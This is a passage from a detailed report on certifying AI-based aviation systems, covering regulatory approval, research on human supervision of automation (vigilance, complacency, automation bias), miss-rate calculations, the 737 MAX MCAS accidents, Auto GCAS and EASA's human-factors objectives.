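- **The formal agreement.** The FAA would record its conditions in an issue paper, while EASA would use its own project documents or a special condition.

Every retrained version could reopen both sets of evidence, which makes frequent updates expensive.

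A shared standard would remove part of this duplication, as DO-178C did for software. ED-324/ARP6983 is the main candidate, but Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the FAA was concerned that it emphasises the development process over the finished model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also want the two authorities to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement, and to run joint pilot projects. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, so they have an interest in lower certification costs, but duplicated work could also delay systems that improve safety.

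The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented in August 2025 covers supervised, non-adaptive models up to level C on aircraft and SWAL 2 in air traffic management. EASA's guidance stops at SWAL 3, so a SWAL 2 tool could follow the draft and still fall outside what EASA accepts. The draft excludes human factors, so even if both authorities adopt it, a manufacturer will still have to show each of them separately that pilots can understand the system and correct it in time.

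## How people perform when they supervise automation

Whether a pilot can correct a system in time depends partly on how months of working with it affect the pilot's attention and skills. Psychologists were studying this long before authorities began to write rules for AI, and much of their work builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the person who supervises it.

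### Why automation leaves people the hardest tasks

Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, often with little support, and usually has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge described experienced plant operators who could move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, and may struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than average, and their skills are likely to have faded by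 then.

Knowledge also fades, because people quickly recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

The person taking over also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. According to Bainbridge, manual operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A controller who suddenly has to take over from version 4 of the conflict tool, which works alone until it cannot find a solution, may have only a minute or two to do this.

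Watching is also difficult because a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster. The person therefore cannot check each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person has little basis for rejecting its answers. In version 3, which sends turns to aircraft by itself, an odd-looking turn may be a mistake or a better solution than the controller would have found.

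Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies, not all of which counted against automation. In one, an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit simulator, although people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. She also observed that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where these problems persist.

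### Declining vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep looking for a rare signal. Bainbridge cited experiments, published by Mackworth in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect the signal instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

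The signal can be extremely rare in air traffic control. In the sector from the earlier worked example, the conflict tool would miss about one conflict every 4,200 hours. A controller working that sector 1,000 hours a year would encounter a miss about once every four years.

Experienced professionals also struggle to keep their minds on an automated task. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 20% of the time. This fell to about 12% when they moved the controls themselves but followed guidance on the display, and to 7% when they flew without that guidance. These figures indicate a risk to vigilance rather than how often pilots miss signals,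 since a pilot whose mind wanders may still notice a failure.

### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their findings in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance.

Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

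After about 20 minutes, people supervising automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people supervising automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, both groups detected failures very efficiently.

People who only monitored the automation did well in this experiment, which suggests that complacency is different from declining vigilance. Boredom should impair people most when they have nothing to do but watch. Those with other work had apparently shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which is often sensible.

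Regulators prefer frozen models, which behave more consistently than models that keep learning. But that consistency can weaken supervision, since people in the experiment checked less when reliability was constant. Designers could not solve the problem by adding artificial failures because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would then stop trusting the system. An air traffic service provider could instead limit the other work that a controller does while supervising the tool. The experiment supports that idea, but it used a desktop simulation, so it does not show how much a trained controller would improve.

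### Automation bias

A person with automation bias relies on an aid's output instead of checking the situation. This can lead to errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment with 80 students, published in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, written for NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched several gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft symbol passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses.

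The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right, so any student who checked them could have known what to do. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for events where the aid made a mistake are derived from the averages in Skitka's report.

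| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 at which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce (any response counted) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 at which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed about two-thirds of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Overconfidence in the aid's accuracy does not explain these errors, because the students estimated that it announced only about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

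The aid still raised the total score, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. With it, the group gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where the aid was wrong. If each error on those twelve events had done twice as much harm as an ordinary error, the group would have been better off without the aid. A missed conflict could easily do twice as much harm as a slow response to a routine request.

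Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. However, the students had only two five-minute practice runs on a simplified task, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often airline crews would make the same mistakes. Skitka reported that two-person crews also showed automation bias in a parallel NASA simulation with pilots, although no pilots worked alone for comparison. Mosier and other colleagues later found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to errors of omission.

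Adding a second person made no significant difference in Skitka's next experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" with each one, did not help either. Students trained about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but the training did not reduce errors of omission.

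These results matter for tools that are exempt from qualification because someone verifies their output. People may not verify the output even when a procedure requires it, and a second inspector who relies on the same display may add little. Professionals may take this duty more seriously than students earning course credit, but an applicant would need evidence that they do.

### Loss of situation awareness and manual skill

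Situation awareness and skill tend to decline together, because a pilot who stops following the progress of the flight also stops practising that skill. Casner and colleagues tested both in 16 pilots who all flew the 747 for US carriers and had an average of almost 18,000 flight hours.

The pilots mostly flew well by hand. Without the autopilot or display guidance, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments during the arrival, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. They strayed from the assigned speed somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

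The pilots had the most trouble with speed when they used only part of the automation. During a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away, they went off speed in 38% of cases with display guidance and the automatic throttle, compared with 6% with neither. The researchers saw similar errors during the arrival and suspected that some pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when using it without the autopilot. Switching off one aid may therefore leave a combination that is harder to manage than full manual control.

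The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. All of them had trained with beacons, but none still practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment, yet four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. The pilots made the serious mistakes because they lost track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

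Instrument failures exposed a similar weakness. The researchers disabled the automatic warnings, introduced faults and told the co-pilot, who was part of the experiment, to offer no advice. In all but one case the pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but many did not solve the problem. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit worked correctly. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 came close enough to a stall to trigger the stall warning. An authority that asks only whether end users notice errors would miss cases where they notice an error but don't resolve it.

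Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in these errors between pilots. The researchers found no such link for hand-flying. One explanation is that pilots keep their navigation skills if they actively follow what the computer does. But weaker navigators could also find the flight harder to follow and lose interest as a result.

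The study could identify weak skills but not measure how much automation had weakened them, because it had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that used less automation. Older research supports the general pattern. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that people kept most of their hand-eye flying skills after four months without practice, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly.

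Many proposed AI aids take over mental work such as diagnosing faults, comparing options and planning a route. If an airline responded by scheduling more hand-flying, its pilots would be practising the skills that last longest. They also need to practise planning and diagnosis without the aid.

### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Automation that improves ordinary work may make the rare failure worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a meta-analysis that members of the group published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. DOA stands for degree of automation.

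For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated. They counted a version as more automated if it did more of the same function, or if it also handled a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They then calculated whether each result tended to rise or fall with the rank, on a scale from +1 (always rises) to −1 (always falls):

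| Result | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

The benefit for routine work was clear. The evidence of harm was weaker but still statistically significant. The result for situation awareness only just reached significance, and the fall in workload narrowly missed it. These correlations measure how consistently performance changed, so a designer cannot use them to calculate how much worse a person would do after a failure.

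The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to helping select an action. In the conflict tool, this is the step from version 1, which highlights two aircraft, to version 2, which proposes a turn. On EASA's scale, it is the step from Level 1A to Level 1B. The end user has full authority at both levels, so leaving the final decision to the controller does not avoid the problem. A controller who receives a proposed turn has less need to work out how the traffic will develop, and may be less prepared when the proposals stop.

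The meta-analysis covered failures in which the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. A learned model may instead keep working and give a plausible wrong answer, a failure closer to the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that too few of the 18 experiments tested real operators in complex settings.

### The challenge from realistic control rooms

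Jamieson and Skraaning think this gap undermines the whole model of automation levels. They argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks and behave too unpredictably for designers to deduce how operators will perform from a level of automation. They based this view partly on their own simulator research, including the four studies that *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) presents as their "road to disillusionment".

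In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators, using data from a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and behaviour. Nuclear operators tested the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, and it improved their situation awareness, as measured in the study. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

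Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the model, because the aid never failed. The fault was a valve in the plant that did not close, and the computerised procedure kept working normally. A more automated aid might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, even if the same crew would struggle after losing the aid.

They also criticised the measurements. In the situation awareness test, operators had to identify which plant readings were important, but not what the readings were at that moment. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt followed the pattern the lumberjack model predicts.

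The strongest objection is that the aid never failed, so the study provides little evidence about errors by the automation itself. But this objection does not strengthen the original evidence, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it remains unsettled whether the effect applies to complex work. Other research in realistic settings gives some reason to expect benefits when conditions are difficult. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, found that perceived workload in a complex control environment fell as automation increased, during both normal work and disruption. Performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation, although a middle level offered much of the benefit.

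Aviation faces both kinds of failure. An engine may fail while an AI assistant works correctly, or the assistant may recommend the wrong airport while the aircraft works correctly. Good performance in the first case is no evidence of good performance in the second, so an applicant should test them separately. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson revisited what researchers should count as an automation failure, this time drawing on airline accidents. Some of their critics still dispute the control-room result, and another commentator has suggested using Bayesian statistics to judge how strongly such data indicate that there is no effect.

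### What learned aids change

None of the experiments described above tested pilots or controllers with a machine-learning or language-model aid. Skitka's aid followed a script, and the automation in the 747 simulator was conventional. The nearest evidence from professionals comes from medicine, where radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision aid gave them wrong recommendations. This matches what Skitka found with students, but radiologists usually do not have to act within a minute.

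A learned aid may also be harder to check than the one in Skitka's experiments. Her students could look at gauges that were always right. A controller who doubts a predicted climb rate can only compare it with their own estimate, because no instrument shows the future rate. Experienced controllers may estimate it better than those who have always used the aid. The experiments cannot show how often either group would catch a wrong prediction.

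The pattern of errors is different too. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied reliability over time, but a learned model's reliability varies with the situation. In the earlier example, the conflict tool missed 0.3% of conflicts involving aircraft with a new type of engine, far more than for other aircraft. A controller who knew this could check those aircraft more carefully. But they made up only 2% of conflicts, so in a sector with two conflicts an hour, the tool would miss one of theirs about once in 8,000 hours. No controller could learn the pattern from experience, so someone would have to tell them about it.

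Failures are also much rarer in a useful product than in a laboratory. Skitka's aid left six events unannounced in 67 minutes, whereas the conflict tool misses one conflict in about 4,200 hours, so the laboratory failures were more than 20,000 times as frequent. Experimenters need frequent failures to get enough data, but people may become less watchful when failures are rare. If so, the detection rates from these experiments overstate how often people would catch failures in operation.

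Language models can give fluent advice, whereas the aid in Skitka's experiment gave short instructions. Bainbridge noted that people react more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out what to do themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice in thinking for themselves. A cockpit assistant that guides a crew through a fault could have both effects. It could also help by reminding the crew to check another instrument, which several of Casner's pilots failed to do. Testing for these effects would require comparing crews with and without the assistant, both on faults it diagnoses correctly and on faults it misdiagnoses.

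Loss of skill will take the longest to measure. The pilots and controllers who test these aids today learned to work without them, and may catch errors that later colleagues would miss. Good trial results with today's staff would therefore need to be confirmed some years after an aid is introduced, with people who trained with it from the start.

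## How much safety can rest on human intervention

People who supervise automation miss some of its errors. A safety assessment has to turn this into a number, because the harm that gets through depends on two rates:

$$\text{rate of harmful outcomes} = \text{rate of harmful system errors} \times \text{miss rate}$$

The miss rate is the share of harmful system errors that the end user fails to detect and correct in time. It includes errors that a pilot notices but corrects too late or in the wrong way.

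Suppose a cockpit system makes one harmful error in 10,000 flight hours, a hypothetical rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The table shows how many of these errors the crew could miss without exceeding the permitted rates for large aeroplanes.

| Effect of a missed error | Permitted rate per flight hour | Errors the crew may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |

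If the crew misses one error in ten, harmful outcomes occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is acceptable when a missed error has a major effect, but a hundred times too frequent when it has a hazardous one. For hazardous effects, the crew could miss no more than one error in 1,000. The students in Skitka's study missed 41% of unannounced events. Crews may do far better with an obvious failure, but an applicant would need about 3,000 staged errors without a miss to support a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

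Errors that the crew catches must also be rare. If dealing with one takes so much work that the effect is major, such errors may occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. The system in the example makes ten times as many, so it would exceed this limit even if the crew caught every error.

### Why the two rates are linked

In practice, lowering the error rate in the formula tends to raise the miss rate, because a more reliable system gives its users less practice at catching errors and more reason to trust it. Suppose designers cut the error rate tenfold, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the miss rate climbs from one in ten to one in two because crews now hardly ever see an error. The rate of harmful outcomes then falls only by half, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

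Errors may also be most common when people are least able to catch them. Here is another invented system, which works in two kinds of conditions:

| Conditions | Share of hours | Errors per hour | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 |
| Busy | 10% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 2 |

The average error rate is again 10⁻⁴, and the miss rate, averaged over working hours, is about 6%. Multiplying the two averages gives about 6 × 10⁻⁶ harmful outcomes per hour, which is within the limit for major effects. But most of the errors occur in busy hours, when people miss half of them. Calculating each condition separately and adding the results gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, about seven times as high and well over the limit.

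The formula still holds, because users of this system do miss 41% of its errors. The mistake is to measure the miss rate in ordinary conditions and apply it to errors that mostly happen in difficult ones, which is easy to do with a learned model. For example, a storm that forces aircraft off their usual routes gives the controller more to do and may also take the conflict tool into situations that were rare in its training data.

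### The time budget

A person can correct an error only if four steps fit into the time before harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The last step ends when the correction takes effect, which may be well after the person starts to act. In the earlier example, version 3 of the conflict tool turned one aircraft towards another 20 nautical miles away, and the two lost their minimum separation after one minute. If controllers take an average of 15 seconds to notice the bad turn, 5 to understand it, 10 to choose a better one, and 15 to send the new instruction and get the aircraft to respond, the average total is 45 seconds. That seems to leave a comfortable margin.

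However, the miss rate depends on the slowest responses. If total response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about 7% of them exceed a minute. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the controllers would need 76 seconds, so the tool could not be allowed to make such a turn when the aircraft are less than about 24 nautical miles apart. Even 76 seconds is optimistic, because a few people usually take much longer than a bell curve predicts.

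### The response times that certification guidance assumes

Engineers who design aircraft systems also need figures for how quickly pilots respond. The US rule on autopilots and related equipment, the FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, assumes that the pilot begins to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time", but gives no figure. Under that assumption, it forbids malfunctions that create a hazardous deviation from the flight path.

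The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), is more specific, and the FAA still lists it as active. For a sudden autopilot failure, it separates the time to recognise the problem from the time between recognition and the first corrective action:

| Phase of flight | Recognition | Reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | At least 1 second | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
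| Manoeuvring and approach | At least 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | At least 1 second | None | 1 second |

An applicant may use a shorter recognition time but has to justify it. But pilots usually notice slow failures only when the instruments show that the aircraft has strayed. The FAA accepts that a sideways drift in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant time, but it allows applicants to assume that the pilot is monitoring carefully on approach. The research on complacency gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

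These figures started as instructions for test flights. The test pilot, who knows what is about to fail, waits for the set time before recovering, which shows that the aircraft is still controllable after a delay. It does not show that an airline pilot will respond within four seconds, but applicants seem to have used the figures to assume this, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), an analysis by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA).

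That observation comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 review of how the FAA certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The reviewers found no study that supported the figures. Several FAA studies instead found that some private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and occasionally many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Active airline pilots in a NASA study also took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

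### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to respond quickly and correctly to a false activation of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Engineers had specified the behaviour of MCAS, which was conventional software with no machine learning.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reading of the angle was above a set threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

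Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined this rating. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing had made, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
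- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The "major" rating therefore applied only if the pilots handled a false activation well. If they did not, the aircraft could crash. If false activations had happened as often as the major class permits, about 10⁻⁵ per hour, crews could have mishandled only one in 10,000 without the resulting crashes exceeding the limit for catastrophic failures. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which a single faulty sensor could cause a false activation.

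Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator, and repeated the evaluation after it extended MCAS to lower speeds. The testers only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating the cause. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the controls become heavier, but they did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor set off in a real aircraft.

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. During take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the crew received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected it, and MCAS acted again. This happened more than 20 times in one six-minute period. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements,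 and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Another crew had flown the aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. They turned it on again, saw the problem return, and left the trim off for the rest of the flight.

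On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of the fault and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. In December it assessed the risk of another crash and decided that the MAX could keep flying. An expert panel later recommended 13 improvements to how the FAA assesses such risks, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

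On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But MCAS had already put the aircraft out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

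None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to calculate a miss rate, especially since investigators examined them because something had gone wrong. But the flights do show that the two rates in the formula can share a cause, because the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also produced the warnings that made the problem harder to diagnose. The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches but still did not recover the aircraft, much like the 747 pilots who noticed a fault without resolving it.

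The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, while both accident investigations were still open. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a fault could produce, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It wanted the manufacturers of all other large aeroplanes certified in the United States to do the same, and the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that help crews identify the most urgent problem, and then to require such systems.

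Boeing changed the MCAS software to add further layers of protection. The US Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA (2021) summarized one section as prohibiting new type certificates unless the applicant has used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. The text of the Act, which GAMA reproduces, is weaker because the ban starts only after the FAA has issued the regulations it considers necessary following an expert review. Another section requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their evaluations.

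Guidance changed more slowly. In 2022, EASA published a memo on human factors in the assessments that assign severity classes, and in December the FAA published draft guidance on safety assessment. In May 2023, GAMA still found no guidance on how to check assumptions about crew response. It recommended that industry write a method for checking them, including those about response times. Manufacturers know their systems best, but they also benefit from optimistic assumptions about pilots, so the authorities would need to examine the method closely.

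### When waiting for a person is more dangerous

Sometimes the person cannot respond. Fighter pilots may lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that warnings had reached their limit because they depend on the pilot to act. A large further reduction in accidents would require a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and hands it back.

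The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path from its position and performance and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) waits until the last instant to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying. A warning has to come earlier to give the pilot time to respond. At 500 knots an aircraft covers about 3,400 feet in four seconds, so in low-level training a warning four seconds earlier would often sound when the pilot had the situation under control. Pilots who hear many needless warnings may start to ignore them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on the absence of needless recoveries and on recoveries that resembled what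 the pilots would have done themselves.

According to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights in development testing without a failure. If operational cases resembled the tests, this would support a failure rate of no more than about one in 560 with 95% confidence, whereas a warning always fails if the pilot is unconscious.

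The US Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014. By July 2020 it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it. Lockheed Martin later raised the count to 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. The US Navy also plans to install it on two aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

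The counts come from the system's developers, and each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Some cases leave little doubt. In one, a student pilot had lost consciousness and the aircraft was heading for the ground when the system began to pull up. The pilot came round during the recovery and pulled up harder.

Whether a machine should act without waiting for a human also depends on the harm it does when it acts by mistake. Suppose a fighter gets into a dangerous dive once in 100,000 hours and pilots fail to respond to one warning in five. With warnings alone, that gives two crashes per million hours. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from such crashes. An automatic system that kept the same share of dives from ending in a crash would leave 0.2 crashes per million hours. If it also activated falsely once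 in 100,000 hours, and one false activation in a hundred caused a crash, that would add 0.1. The total of 0.3 is about a seventh of the figure for warnings alone. All the rates in this example except the 98% are invented.

If half of the false activations caused a crash, they would add five crashes per million hours and make the automatic system much worse than the warning. Like Auto GCAS, MCAS acted without pilot input, but its false activations pushed the nose down. A false recovery by Auto GCAS normally takes the aircraft upwards, so it is much less likely to cause a crash.

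Letting the pilot override an automatic system can make the system less safe. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, pilots insisted on having final authority, so an early test team let them override the automatic recovery at any time. Testing showed that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum safe height. The operational system still has an override, so its designers had to balance the risk of an accidental input against the risk of a false recovery that the pilot could not stop.

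Civil aviation has a similar system for emergencies, Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified for light aircraft in 2020. If the pilot stops responding, Autoland takes over, chooses an airport and lands. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes its first use in a real emergency, near Denver in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and, according to the owner, were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned, which made them the backup for a system designed to replace them in an emergency.

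### When a person is a real barrier

An end user who is to protect against a system's errors first needs a way to see them that doesn't depend on that system. A controller who can see all the traffic may notice that version 3 has turned one aircraft towards another. If the tool hides the second aircraft, the miss rate is close to 100%, even for an attentive controller with plenty of time.

The correction also has to last. Pilots of the MAX could stop MCAS with the trim switches, but it could start again five seconds later. Version 3 would have the same weakness if the tool, still working from the same wrong prediction, resent a turn that the controller had cancelled. A command that stops the tool from giving that aircraft further instructions would make the controller a much stronger barrier.

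The person must also be able to cope with whatever else is happening. A controller might reliably catch one bad turn but miss most such turns when a radar fault affects ten aircraft at once. An assessor should therefore start from each possible cause of failure and work out all its effects on the tool, the display and the controller's workload.

To find out how much a safety case depends on the person, the applicant sets the person's miss rate to 100% and checks whether the system still meets its target. If it does, human oversight provides extra protection. If it doesn't, the applicant must state the miss rate it relies on and provide evidence for it.

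In the earlier worked example, setting the miss rate to 100% could raise version 1 of the conflict tool to software assurance level 2, a level at which EASA does not yet accept learned models.

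## Designing alerts, explanations and the division of authority

A controller can correct a bad turn only if the display shows it in time and the tool stops when told to, and both depend on the design. EASA sets out its expectations in the human-factors chapter of Issue 02, which has ten objectives on explaining a system's output to end users and 34 on how the person and the system work together. None of these objectives is binding yet, although Unmanned Airspace reports that NPA 2025-07, the first rule proposal, also addresses human factors.

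### Which objectives apply at which AI level

| Function | What the designer provides | AI level |
|---|---|---|
| General interface | Displays and controls that follow existing human-factors rules and guidelines | 1A and above |
| Operational explainability | Understandable, relevant and timely information on how the system reached a result | 1B and above |
| Situation representation | The system's own record of the traffic, the equipment and what the end user is doing | 2A and 2B |
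| Checking decisions | Feedback early enough for the end user to check or veto a decision | 2A and 2B |
| Collaboration | Shared situation awareness, arguments for a solution, changes to the division of tasks | 2B |
| Speech and gesture | Confirmation of what the end user meant, and a way to clear up misunderstandings | 2A and 2B, if the design uses them |
| Errors and failures | Tolerance of the end user's mistakes, diagnosis of failures, help with recovery | 2A and 2B |

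EASA asks for no special explanations at Level 1A because it expects these systems to change the end user's work very little. Designers of systems for large aeroplanes follow CS 25.1302, the existing rule on cockpit design. For air traffic control, EASA acknowledges that the EU regulation on air traffic services contains no human-factors requirements for equipment design, and it refers applicants to existing methods such as SESAR's Human Performance Assessment Process.

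Version 1 of the conflict tool, which only highlights aircraft, is Level 1A, so the explainability objectives don't apply to it. No design rule for controllers' equipment takes their place, so a provider that buys such a tool would have to set its own standard for the alerts.

### Why most alerts can be false

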